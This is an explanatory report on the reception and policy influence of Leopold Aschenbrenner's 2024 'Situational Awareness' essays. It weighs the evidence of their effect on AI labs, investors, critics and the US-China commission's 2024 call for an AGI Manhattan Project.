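# The influence of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" essays on Washington and the AI industry

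## What the essays said and what would count as influence

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, posted online on 4 June 2024. He forecast that AI systems would be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that the United States government would then have to take charge of the technology. Sixteen months after the essays appeared, the magazine Fortune profiled him in Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025), with a headline that credited him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." That influence is harder to establish than the headline implies, because much of what Aschenbrenner foresaw was already under way when he wrote, and a correct forecast is not evidence that it helped to cause the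 event.

Aschenbrenner, who was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people might control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at the company. He said the real reason was an earlier memo in which he called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that his security concerns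 "did not lead to his separation". Goldman reports both versions without deciding between them. The essays appeared two months after his dismissal, alongside an investment fund named after them.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner's opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He counts it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By his estimate, computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He puts the gain from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which he likens to a preschooler, to its GPT-4 of 2023, which he likens to a "smart high schooler", at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He expected another three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, a factor of 100,000. He also expected gains from "unhobbling",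 his term for changes such as giving a model tools, a longer memory and time to reason, which would turn a chatbot into something closer to a remote colleague.

Aschenbrenner extrapolated to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, by about 2027. His test for AGI was a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He called the date "strikingly plausible" but conceded that the error bars were large, partly because the laboratories were running out of internet text to train on. He thought two orders of magnitude of extra computing power very likely by the end of 2027 and three plausible, and he guessed that algorithms would add another two. The total is four or five, so his best guess of five depends on the higher figure for computing power.

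*From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that progress will speed up once AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines perhaps 100 million automated researchers working day and night and compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result by the end of the decade would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. He considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most serious objection, but answers that automated researchers could use the available computing power at least ten times more effectively than human researchers.

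*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that the largest training cluster, the linked chips on which a company trains a single model, will grow from roughly $500 million and 10 megawatts in 2022 to more than $1 trillion and 100 gigawatts around 2030. That much power is over a fifth of current American electricity production. In another chapter, Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought this mattered so much because superintelligence would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, China was still in the running, and "the free world's very survival" would depend on who developed it first.

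The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is a US government AGI project, which *The Project* predicted would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this had to mean outright nationalisation, and considered the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin a likelier model.

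Two ways of presenting AI recur throughout this report, and people can adopt either one without the other. Race framing presents advanced AI as a contest the United States must win against China. Buildout framing presents chips, data centres and electricity as the decisive means of leading in AI. A utility executive, for example, can adopt the buildout framing without holding any view on China.

### Whom he addressed

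Most of Aschenbrenner's requests are to people in government. He wanted the big clusters built in the United States or in close democratic allies, and above all not in the Gulf. To make this possible, he was willing to burn natural gas, exempt projects from federal environmental review, speed up approval of transmission lines and open federal land. He wanted officials to start a crash programme on security a couple of years before the crisis and to decide in advance who would command the government project. In a footnote, he proposed Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. He also called for a tight alliance of democracies, and for an offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

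He asked less of everyone else, though some of his requests were demanding. He wrote that laboratory staff should expect vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed rooms, and should treat a summons to the project as a duty. He considered the clean-energy commitments of Microsoft, Google and Amazon an obstacle to building quickly. In a footnote, he asked readers in Progress Studies, a loose intellectual movement concerned with how science and institutions advance, to work out how such a project could be made competent. He gave investors a hint, leaving what it all meant for the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC "as an exercise for the reader" and adding that it was "still not even close to fully priced in".

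Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim about the project is "not normative, but descriptive", a prediction of what will happen whether people like it or not. Yet in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and writes that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better". He therefore both predicts the project and argues for it. If Washington does set up something like it, his admirers can say that he foresaw it and his critics that he talked the government into it, and the event alone will not show which is right.

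Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner meant the essays, in a sense, as the AI era's equivalent of George Kennan's "Long Telegram". In February 1946 Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, cabled Washington an analysis of Soviet conduct. Officials passed it around, and historians commonly treat it as a founding text of containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion. The comparison is a large claim about what a single document can do. Kennan was also writing from inside the State Department to superiors who had asked for an analysis, whereas Aschenbrenner held no office and published for the public.

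Aschenbrenner's favoured precedent is the physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter about the atomic bomb that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. As Aschenbrenner tells the story, the letter led to a committee, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December of that year, more than two years after Szilard's warning reached Roosevelt.

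### Four grades of influence

"Influence" covers several things that need quite different evidence. The weakest is exposure, meaning that someone came across the essays, which is easy to show but proves little. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* slides (2024), from an engineering college in Indiana, take students through the chapters. They show that a class encountered the argument in November 2024, but not what the students thought of it. Press coverage, download counts and reports that officials were sharing the file are also evidence of exposure.

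Adopting the essays' wording is a stronger sign of influence. To count, a phrase must be one that a speaker used after June 2024, had not used before, and is unlikely to have picked up elsewhere. The title phrase fails this test. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that "situational awareness" is an ordinary military and business term, and AI researchers already used it for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. "Manhattan Project" fails too. "Unhobbling" would work well because Aschenbrenner introduces it as his own label, so its use in a Pentagon paper would suggest that the essays were the source. Even then, a person may use his vocabulary without sharing his view.

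Showing that the essays changed someone's belief requires evidence of what that person believed before and after reading them. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early critical reply in the national-security journal Lawfare, cites a survey in which AI researchers did not expect an even chance of automating work like their own until 2060. An official who held a similar date in May 2024, moved to 2027 that summer and named the essays as the reason would be a clear case of influence. Praise is much weaker evidence, because readers tend to praise what they already think. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, told Goldman that the essays crystallised what many AI researchers had felt. If he is right, those researchers already shared the essays' view and did not change their minds.

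The most demanding grade is a changed decision, where somebody spent money, signed an order or dropped a plan and would otherwise have done something else. The best evidence would be two drafts of a memo with different recommendations, with the essays cited only in the later one. The evidence available is closer to an anecdote in Goldman's profile. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, a large fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." That looks like a changed decision. But the story appears alongside the recollections of Graham Duncan, who invests in Aschenbrenner's fund and advises it, and the analyst was relying on Aschenbrenner's standing as an investor, which the essays may have helped to create, rather than on their argument.

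The grades need not come in order. A politician who has wanted cheaper power plant permits for twenty years may cite the essays as a new justification. The essays have then changed the politician's wording, but not the belief or the decision.

### Four tests

The question is ultimately one of counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the essays. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so four tests serve as a substitute, and each catches a different mistake.

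Timing is the crudest test. A decision made before 4 June 2024 cannot be an effect of the published text, even if officials announced it later. This cutoff is much firmer for Washington than for people close to Aschenbrenner, for whom it is slightly blurred because they could have encountered his ideas earlier. He thanks friends for comments on drafts, he had been talking in San Francisco about the government project for a year, and a former colleague told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed some of the themes in a talk at an OpenAI staff meeting.

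The next test is whether a document or decision-maker cites the essays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report on how to set up and secure a national AI effort, calls them an "influential manifesto" and credits them with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. The same passage also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had formally recommended such a project, and that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing the idea for years. Such a citation is good evidence of the essays' reputation but weaker evidence that the report depended on them. The absence of a citation is also weak evidence against influence, since officials seldom cite their informal reading.

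Novelty is the hardest test for the essays to pass. A policy's resemblance to them is evidence of influence only if the two share something not found in earlier sources. Within three weeks of publication, Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the work a "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations". An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had written up what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner himself states that he drew on public information, general knowledge of the field, San Francisco gossip and his own ideas. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, whom he quotes, and the growth rates come largely from the research group Epoch AI. Specific claims, such as the 2027–28 date for a government project or the merger of the laboratories into it,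 are better candidates for tracing influence.

Finally, judging the essays' influence requires asking what other causes were pushing the same way, and how strongly. Nvidia's data-centre sales had risen from about $14 billion to about $90 billion a year in the twelve months before the essays came out. Aschenbrenner himself writes that AGI had by then gone from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. After the essays were published, DeepSeek released R1, which many commentators called a "Sputnik moment".

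To see how the tests work together, suppose that in the spring of 2025 a president signs an order that shortens environmental review for data centres and the gas plants that supply them, on the ground that America must stay ahead of China. The trillion-dollar-cluster chapter contains every element of the order and came out ten months earlier, so the order passes on timing. It names no source. It does badly on novelty, because the chapter's evidence was already public: press reports of a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI cluster, Amazon's purchase of a data-centre campus beside a nuclear plant, and utilities that had raised their five-year forecast of growth in demand from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent. Those companies are also the rival cause, since they needed electricity and would have asked for faster permits even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

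The order therefore passes only one of the four tests, the easiest. Failing the other three leaves influence unproven but doesn't rule it out, since an aide may have read the chapter without mentioning it. A drafting note that cited the chapter would change this conclusion, as would an unusual detail that few others would have supplied, such as Aschenbrenner's estimate that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells.

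## First-hand accounts from readers in AI companies, investment firms and Washington

Goldman's profile for Fortune has the fullest collection of first-hand accounts of the essays. She spoke to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner's, along with investors and other people in Silicon Valley. Several spoke anonymously because they worried about the consequences of discussing powerful people in AI, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment. By the time the profile came out in October 2025, her sources had had sixteen months to see how his forecasts were turning out, and his fund had reported large gains. The few surviving accounts from 2024 are more valuable because they were given without that hindsight.

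### How the essays spread

OpenAI staff heard some of Aschenbrenner's argument before June 2024. A former employee recalled that he previewed his themes at an all-hands meeting and described him as "a bit abrasive". Goldman does not date the talk or report how the audience reacted, so the account does not show whether staff accepted his ideas.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview released the day the essays appeared, Patel asked Aschenbrenner about his dismissal from OpenAI. Aschenbrenner said he had pressed the company to identify what was confidential in the document it accused him of leaking, and it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28. He said the company also objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project, something he had been telling lots of people in the field.

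The essays' influence is hard to trace because people outside OpenAI had heard about the date and the government project months before Aschenbrenner published. Those would otherwise be among the easiest claims to follow from one document to another. If a think-tank analyst repeated them in the autumn of 2024, the source could have been the essays or an earlier conversation with Aschenbrenner.

The interview lasted four hours and 31 minutes, according to the listing in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). It covered most of the argument, from the trillion-dollar cluster to Chinese espionage and the choice between state and private control, so people who wouldn't read a 165-page document could hear it instead. Aschenbrenner told Patel that if AGI did arrive, most of the people who came to "feel" it would have first heard about it on the show.

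Patel had close ties to Aschenbrenner and was not a neutral host. He introduced Aschenbrenner as his friend and said that, of the three people who had taught him most about AI, Aschenbrenner was probably the most significant. The two had met as students through the circle around the economist Tyler Cowen. The FTX Future Fund, where Aschenbrenner worked, had given Patel a grant of about $20,000, which kept the podcast going for about six months. Prajan (2026) adds in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a post on a personal blog, that the two men share office space.

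Patel still argued with his guest, asking where the training data would come from for an AI that could behave like a colleague. He also said he doubted that automated researchers would quickly produce superintelligence, since the world has about a hundred times as many researchers as it had a century ago and progress has not become a hundred times faster.

Patel said he had prepared for interviews with other AI researchers over dinners with Aschenbrenner, Sholto Douglas and a few others, where they worked out what to ask. Some of Aschenbrenner's thinking must have reached the audience of Patel's podcast in episodes that never mentioned him.

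Press coverage followed within days. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner* cites a Guardian column by John Naughton from 15 June 2024, headlined with the claim that the US "must make AI its next Manhattan Project". Five days later, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder offered "a reality check" in the science magazine Nautilus. Goldman writes that technology founders and investors were meanwhile sharing the essays with unusual urgency, but she doesn't identify any of them.

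Ivanka Trump, who had advised her father in the White House during his first term but held no office in 2024, shared the essays that September. Brakel (2024) wrote in *Panda vs. Eagle* on Friday 27 September that she had "reshared" them on Wednesday (25 September), and Goldman adds that she praised them. Her post came about six weeks before the election that returned her father to office, and it brought the essays to an audience far beyond the AI world. But neither Brakel nor Goldman reports that Donald Trump or anyone on his campaign read them as a result.

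Five days after that post, Aschenbrenner appeared at Stanford University with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) opens with the essays' summary of their first chapter. All of this shows only that the argument had reached a podcast audience, newspaper readers, an academic seminar and a presidential candidate's daughter by the end of September.

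### Inside the AI companies

The two readers from AI labs who are named, Sholto Douglas and Scott Aaronson, were both friends of Aschenbrenner's. Douglas, who had discussed the essays with him, told Goldman that many researchers focused on the small improvements in each new model, whereas Aschenbrenner was willing to "really bet on the exponential". On this account, the essays gave researchers little new information but followed a trend they already knew about to its conclusion.

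Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years at OpenAI, wrote down his reaction to the essays at the time and described it again in 2025. In his 2024 blog post *Situational Awareness*, he called them "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He wrote that the world was still treating AI as a business story like the internet, when it was also a national-security story like the birth of nuclear weapons. He also wrote, in cruder terms, that he could hardly imagine anyone in the American national-security establishment reading the essays without being terrified.

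Sixteen months later, Aaronson told Goldman that his first thought had been "Oh man, another one", but that as he read the essays he sensed that "some general or national security person" would read them and decide to act. The blog post shows that he already expected this in 2024. But both times he was guessing about other people, and he did not say that he knew of any general who had read the essays or acted on them.

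Goldman's anonymous sources from OpenAI were less enthusiastic. A current employee credited Aschenbrenner with "knowing where the puck is skating". A former researcher said that Aschenbrenner's "superpower" was capturing the attention of powerful people with a story that suited the moment, that America had to beat China and take AI security more seriously. The researcher added that the timing was perfect even if the details were wrong. Others described him as brash or politically clumsy. None had an obvious reason to flatter him, but they still thought that he had reached powerful readers. Because the sources are anonymous, it is impossible to tell which of those readers, if any, they had met.

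These comments fit the view of the AI governance expert who told Goldman that the essays packaged what the leading laboratories already believed. Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel offers some support for that view, at least on timelines, where he was close to his employer's stated position. He said he had not considered a 2027–28 planning date sensitive, because OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment team a four-year planning horizon in 2023.

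Aschenbrenner told Patel that after he took his security memo to board members, he received a formal warning, and someone in human resources said it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI disputes much of his account, but if it is even roughly right, his chapters on espionage and the contest with China were far from common wisdom at the company. The claim that he merely packaged insiders' beliefs is therefore more convincing for his forecasts of AI progress than for his politics.

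The essays can't have changed many minds inside the companies, where people already took the date seriously, but they may have made it easier to talk about. Aschenbrenner told Patel that almost everyone who saw AGI coming was constrained in some way, often because they worked at a lab and could not speak freely. A public document gave these people something they could send to a friend or an official without disclosing their employer's secrets. This is plausible, but no one in Goldman's profile describes doing it.

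Good packaging could matter much more outside the companies. A pension-fund manager or congressional aide did not attend the dinners where researchers discussed these ideas, so a clear summary could be their first encounter with the argument. But if hundreds of insiders held the same views, somebody else might well have published something similar within a year. The packaging claim therefore makes it more likely that the essays changed outsiders' minds, but also that outsiders would have changed their minds without them.

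Personal and financial ties also complicate the testimony from Anthropic, where Douglas works. Avital Balwit, Aschenbrenner's former colleague at the FTX Future Fund, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Goldman reported in 2025 that Balwit and Aschenbrenner were engaged, and Prajan describes her as his wife. Balwit published an essay in the same month as Aschenbrenner's, writing that the next five years might be the last in which she worked. The resemblance does not show that his essays influenced her, since they had known each other for years and ideas could have passed in either direction. By July 2026, Aschenbrenner's investment fund also owned a stake in Anthropic, according to *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times.

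### AI safety researchers

Aschenbrenner came from the same circles as the researchers who worry that AI could cause human extinction. Before he joined Superalignment, he had co-founded the Columbia chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Goldman reports that many of these researchers felt betrayed because they believed he had turned their arguments for caution and regulation into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people "basically think he sold out".

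One former OpenAI researcher said that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of his stoking a race with China or raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". Another suggested that he had either stopped thinking the risk was a big deal or was being disingenuous. A former effective altruism strategist objected to the race narrative as self-fulfilling, and also to his fund, which by then was large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital" to the industry.

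Goldman adds that other safety researchers agreed with most of the predictions and were glad to see them reach more people, but she quotes none of them. The anger is therefore much easier to document than the approval, and readers can't tell from her profile which group was larger. The angry researchers clearly expected the essays to influence people with power, but their anger doesn't prove that this happened.

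The central disagreement appeared within the first few comments on Aaronson's post, when a reader who signed himself "jonathan" wrote that Aschenbrenner would be completely right if anyone knew how to control a superintelligent AI. Since nobody did, he argued, starting a race with China was just about the worst thing the United States could do. Aaronson conceded that the essays had "only pretty weak rebuttals" to this. He accepted their urgency for a different reason, which was that AI might let malicious people destroy the world decades before any AI decided to do so by itself.

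### Investors

The fund's first backers decided to invest before the essays were published. When Patel introduced Aschenbrenner on 4 June 2024, he could already name Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as anchor investors. According to Goldman, Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman contacted him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Some of the backers may have seen drafts of the essays, but their earlier acquaintance with Aschenbrenner probably explains their decision to invest.

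Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge-fund investor, gives the clearest named account of how the essays affected a financier. "I found his paper provocative," he told Goldman. He was struck that Aschenbrenner and Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who became director of research at Aschenbrenner's fund, were insiders building an investment business around their own view. They reminded him of Michael Burry and the few other investors who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages. He did not say that the essays persuaded him to put money into the fund, and his reasons seem to have had at least as much to do with the people as with the essays.

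A second investor, whom Goldman describes as the manager of a leading hedge fund, recalled asking Aschenbrenner why he was starting a hedge fund instead of a venture-capital fund, which would back private start-ups. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would affect the whole economy so deeply that only the world's most liquid markets offered a way to profit from it fully. The manager, who like Duncan had money in the fund when he praised it, was impressed by how quickly Aschenbrenner and his colleagues had learned the business.

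A former OpenAI colleague of Aschenbrenner's, who had since founded a company, told Goldman that they would not trust someone so young, with no experience of managing a fund, unless there were strong controls on what he did. This objection is about Aschenbrenner as a manager and does not depend on whether the essays' forecasts are correct.

The fund soon became a separate source of influence. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted it to be a "brain trust" on AI whose members could speak publicly and advise important people. Patel compared this to a think tank inside a hedge fund, and Aschenbrenner agreed that he would try to build that. Douglas later described the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change", a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice in finance by betting money on his beliefs. An investor who took his advice after mid-2024 might have been responding to the essays, the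 fund's record or Aschenbrenner himself.

The DeepSeek episode of January 2025 shows how hard it is to separate them. Duncan said that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following the company and considered the sell-off an overreaction, so their fund bought. Meanwhile, the analyst reportedly kept another fund from selling by saying "Leopold says it's fine". Duncan thought the episode cemented Aschenbrenner's credibility, though he conceded that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

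Goldman does not name the other fund or the analyst, or say how many shares were at stake. Without those details, nobody can check whether the fund had been about to sell or whether its managers had other reasons to hold. The anecdote was also nine months old when it appeared in print, and it made a fund in which Duncan had invested look good. At most, it shows that some professional investors were treating Aschenbrenner as an authority by early 2025. The Straits Times reported that by 2026 they were studying his quarterly filings for clues about the next AI trade. Those filings contained no argument about China or a government project.

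### Washington

Goldman writes that policymakers and national-security officials circulated the essays like a prized secret assessment, and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers. She names none of the officials and gives no agency, date or source. The Straits Times reports that the essays gained traction among policymakers in Washington, but it also identifies no reader and may only be repeating earlier reporting.

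Very few of the named readers have a connection to government. One is Ivanka Trump, a former White House adviser. Nobody in these accounts names a serving member of Congress, general, intelligence official or White House aide who read the essays, met their author or changed a decision because of him. This gap in the journalism does not prove that no such reader exists. An official who was already thinking about AGI could have read the essays with interest and had no reason to mention them. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's White House adviser on AI, has described thinking about AGI in the White House that predates the essays.

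Aaronson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's message about beating China had reached Washington just as people who wanted faster AI development were gaining power, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and two of President Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. He did not say that any of the three had read the essays, but he worried that such people would use them to support acceleration whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed.

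Patel told the most suggestive story about changing a powerful person's mind. He was at a dinner where Aschenbrenner talked at length to "somebody who has a major voice in how things go". By the end, Patel said, this person was seriously considering a worldview that would have seemed "incredibly alien" at the start. Almost nothing else in the record compares someone's views before and after encountering Aschenbrenner's arguments. But Patel refused to identify the guest, who may have been a chief executive or an investor with no role in government. The dinner also took place before the essays appeared, so the story is evidence of Aschenbrenner's persuasiveness in person, not of the essays' effect on readers.

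Most of the named writers who addressed policymakers directly tried to dissuade them from accepting Aschenbrenner's conclusions. Kannegieter replied in Lawfare on 2 August 2024, less than two months after the essays came out. He warned that leaders who thought the contest for superintelligence was existential and would be over in a few years could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. He cited as precedents the red scares of the Cold War and the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. He blamed that theory for American support for coups in Latin America and for the Vietnam War. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis as the essays.

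Kannegieter argued on technical grounds that the 2027 date depended on four leaps of faith by Aschenbrenner: that GPT-4 was as clever as a good high-school student, that language models could reason, that a shortage of training data would not hold them back, and that researchers would stop them from making things up. On reasoning, Kannegieter cited the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model had scored 43 per cent by July 2024, against a human average of 84. That example is now badly out of date, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version.

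Kannegieter's political argument has held up better because it does not depend on AI staying weak. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that the world was unprepared for AGI, but argued that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do, since they could use the time for safety research and building trust with China. With only three years, they might feel forced to nationalise laboratories or shut out foreign researchers, which he thought would hold back the work needed to make AI safe.

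Brakel was director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He opened his reply with Ivanka Trump's post and wrote that the essays had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". In the subtitle of the newsletter version, *Panda vs. Eagle*, he granted that much of the analysis was correct, but he rejected the policy. He argued that a race makes sense only if the winner can control what it has built, and Aschenbrenner himself called controlling much smarter systems an unsolved problem. If superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would also have good reason to strike before the United States obtained it, which could bring the world to the brink of nuclear war.

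Brakel also thought China might be open to restraint. He cited a letter of praise that President Xi had sent in June 2024 to Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist who had warned about reckless AI development. Brakel wanted Western governments to keep China involved through two AI meetings planned for San Francisco that November and Paris the following February.

Both replies are better evidence than Goldman's unnamed officials that the essays had entered the policy debate, because the writers signed their names and published within four months. Brakel's reply also shows that a policy specialist could accept much of the forecast and still reject the race framing. Both men wrote because they thought officials might adopt Aschenbrenner's views, but neither reports that any official had.

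Two years later, some writers were treating the essays' influence as settled. In Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), Shahid Khan Naeem argued that Silicon Valley was using the contest with China to fend off regulation. The Spanish version, la diaria's *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas*, describes the essays as a founding text of the industry's growing consensus on a new Cold War. Naeem makes a fair case that opinion had moved, since chip companies had lobbied hard against export controls under President Biden. But his evidence that the essays contributed is that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman now say similar things. In one of his examples, Alex Karp, the head of the defence-software company Palantir, argued that either America or China would win the AI race, but cited a different author's book, Samuel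 Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations*.

### Readers who were not persuaded

The critics Goldman quotes mostly question Aschenbrenner's motives, originality or experience. She quotes nobody who read the essays and carried on as before. People seldom give interviews about a document that didn't affect them, so the readers who stayed silent were probably more indifferent than those who spoke, and the essays may have been less persuasive than they appear in her account.

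The 244 comments under Aaronson's blog post fill a little of this gap, because the early ones record what readers thought within days of publication. One reader skimmed the essays, found parts of them well grounded, and compared the rest to the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. A second had seen similar claims before and predicted that systems built on language models would achieve little. Another stopped at the chapter on the intelligence explosion, thinking that a human-level "remote worker" was already speculative and dangerous enough. These readers followed a computer scientist's blog, and Aaronson had just urged them to read the essays. Busy officials with less interest in AI were probably no easier to convince.

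Later events have made it harder to establish how readers reacted at the time. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach graded the forecasts against the evidence available by 21 May 2026. In November 2026 Prajan quoted a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that listed several of the predictions, including enormous spending on AI infrastructure and trouble for traditional software companies, and said that all of them had come true. Readers who dismissed the essays in 2024 now have a reason to forget that they did, and those who found them mildly interesting may remember being more impressed than they were. The fund's forced sale in July 2026 may have led some readers to remember being less impressed.

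One commenter, who signed himself "Y", changed his mind in public. He first wrote that he had given up on the essays during the preface, at the claim that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. He already agreed with the forecasts and thought that tens of thousands of people had reached the same conclusions from public data. But he said he would try again because Aaronson respected the author. Two comments later, a little over halfway through the document, he called it "very compelling". He still thought the few-hundred figure was wrong, but he found the strategic picture different in kind from anything he had considered before.

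## The 2024 call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and other government documents

On 19 November 2024, five and a half months after the essays appeared, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its ten key recommendations. The proposed program is close to the project Aschenbrenner had predicted, which makes the report an obvious official document to examine for the essays' influence.

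### What the commission proposed

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". To reach AGI, it wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build an expensive data centre based on a government order.

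The commission also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a government project could get Nvidia's chips or electrical transformers ahead of other buyers. The rating would not let the government seize a company's property.

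The proposal has no budget, deadline or lead agency. The commission was much more specific about export controls. It listed the departments that should sit on a new task force and gave officials 30 days to tell Congress about certain licences.

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to monitor the national-security effects of trade with China, report every year and recommend action, according to the web page for the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The commission cannot start programmes itself. Some coverage blurred the distinction between the commission and Congress. The headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* credits Congress with the idea, though the article later attributes it to a commission.

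All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. The single vote covered 32 recommendations and nearly 800 pages, so it does not show how strongly each commissioner felt about AGI, but they agreed to count the project among the ten most important proposals. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, nevertheless presented the report to the public without mentioning the project, and referred to AI only once, in a list with semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology. She may have left out the project because she was speaking mainly about economics and left security to her vice-chair.

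### Who put the idea forward

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table". According to *The China Commission's Report*, ChinaTalk's introduction to a podcast interview with Kuiken, he had worked in Congress for two decades, on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and as senior national-security adviser to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who appointed him to the commission.

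Axios does not say when Kuiken made the proposal. The printed record of a commission hearing on 1 February 2024 does not list him among the commissioners, and the text of the November report was current as of 11 October, so he probably made it between those dates. The essays came out almost exactly midway through that period. The published essays could have been his source only if he made the proposal after they appeared. Even then, the idea could have come from anything else he had read or heard about AGI in the Senate, where, by Aschenbrenner's own account, the subject had already come up in hearings.

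Kuiken's account fits what Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House, said the week the report came out. Ball suspected that somebody had inserted the recommendation into a finished report, because its language was unlike the rest and the detailed section on AI did not lead up to it. He was struck by the claim that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The web page of the USCC's *Recommendations* still has "usurp", but the printed report has "surpass". Somebody evidently changed the sentence between versions, though this doesn't show who wrote it or what they had been reading.

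Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, became the proposal's public face because Reuters quoted him on the day of its release. Helberg, also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, said that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously. He does not appear to have claimed the idea as his own, and Kuiken's statement suggests it was not his. But Helberg's views on AI and China were on record before the essays appeared, which makes them unusually useful for judging the essays' influence.

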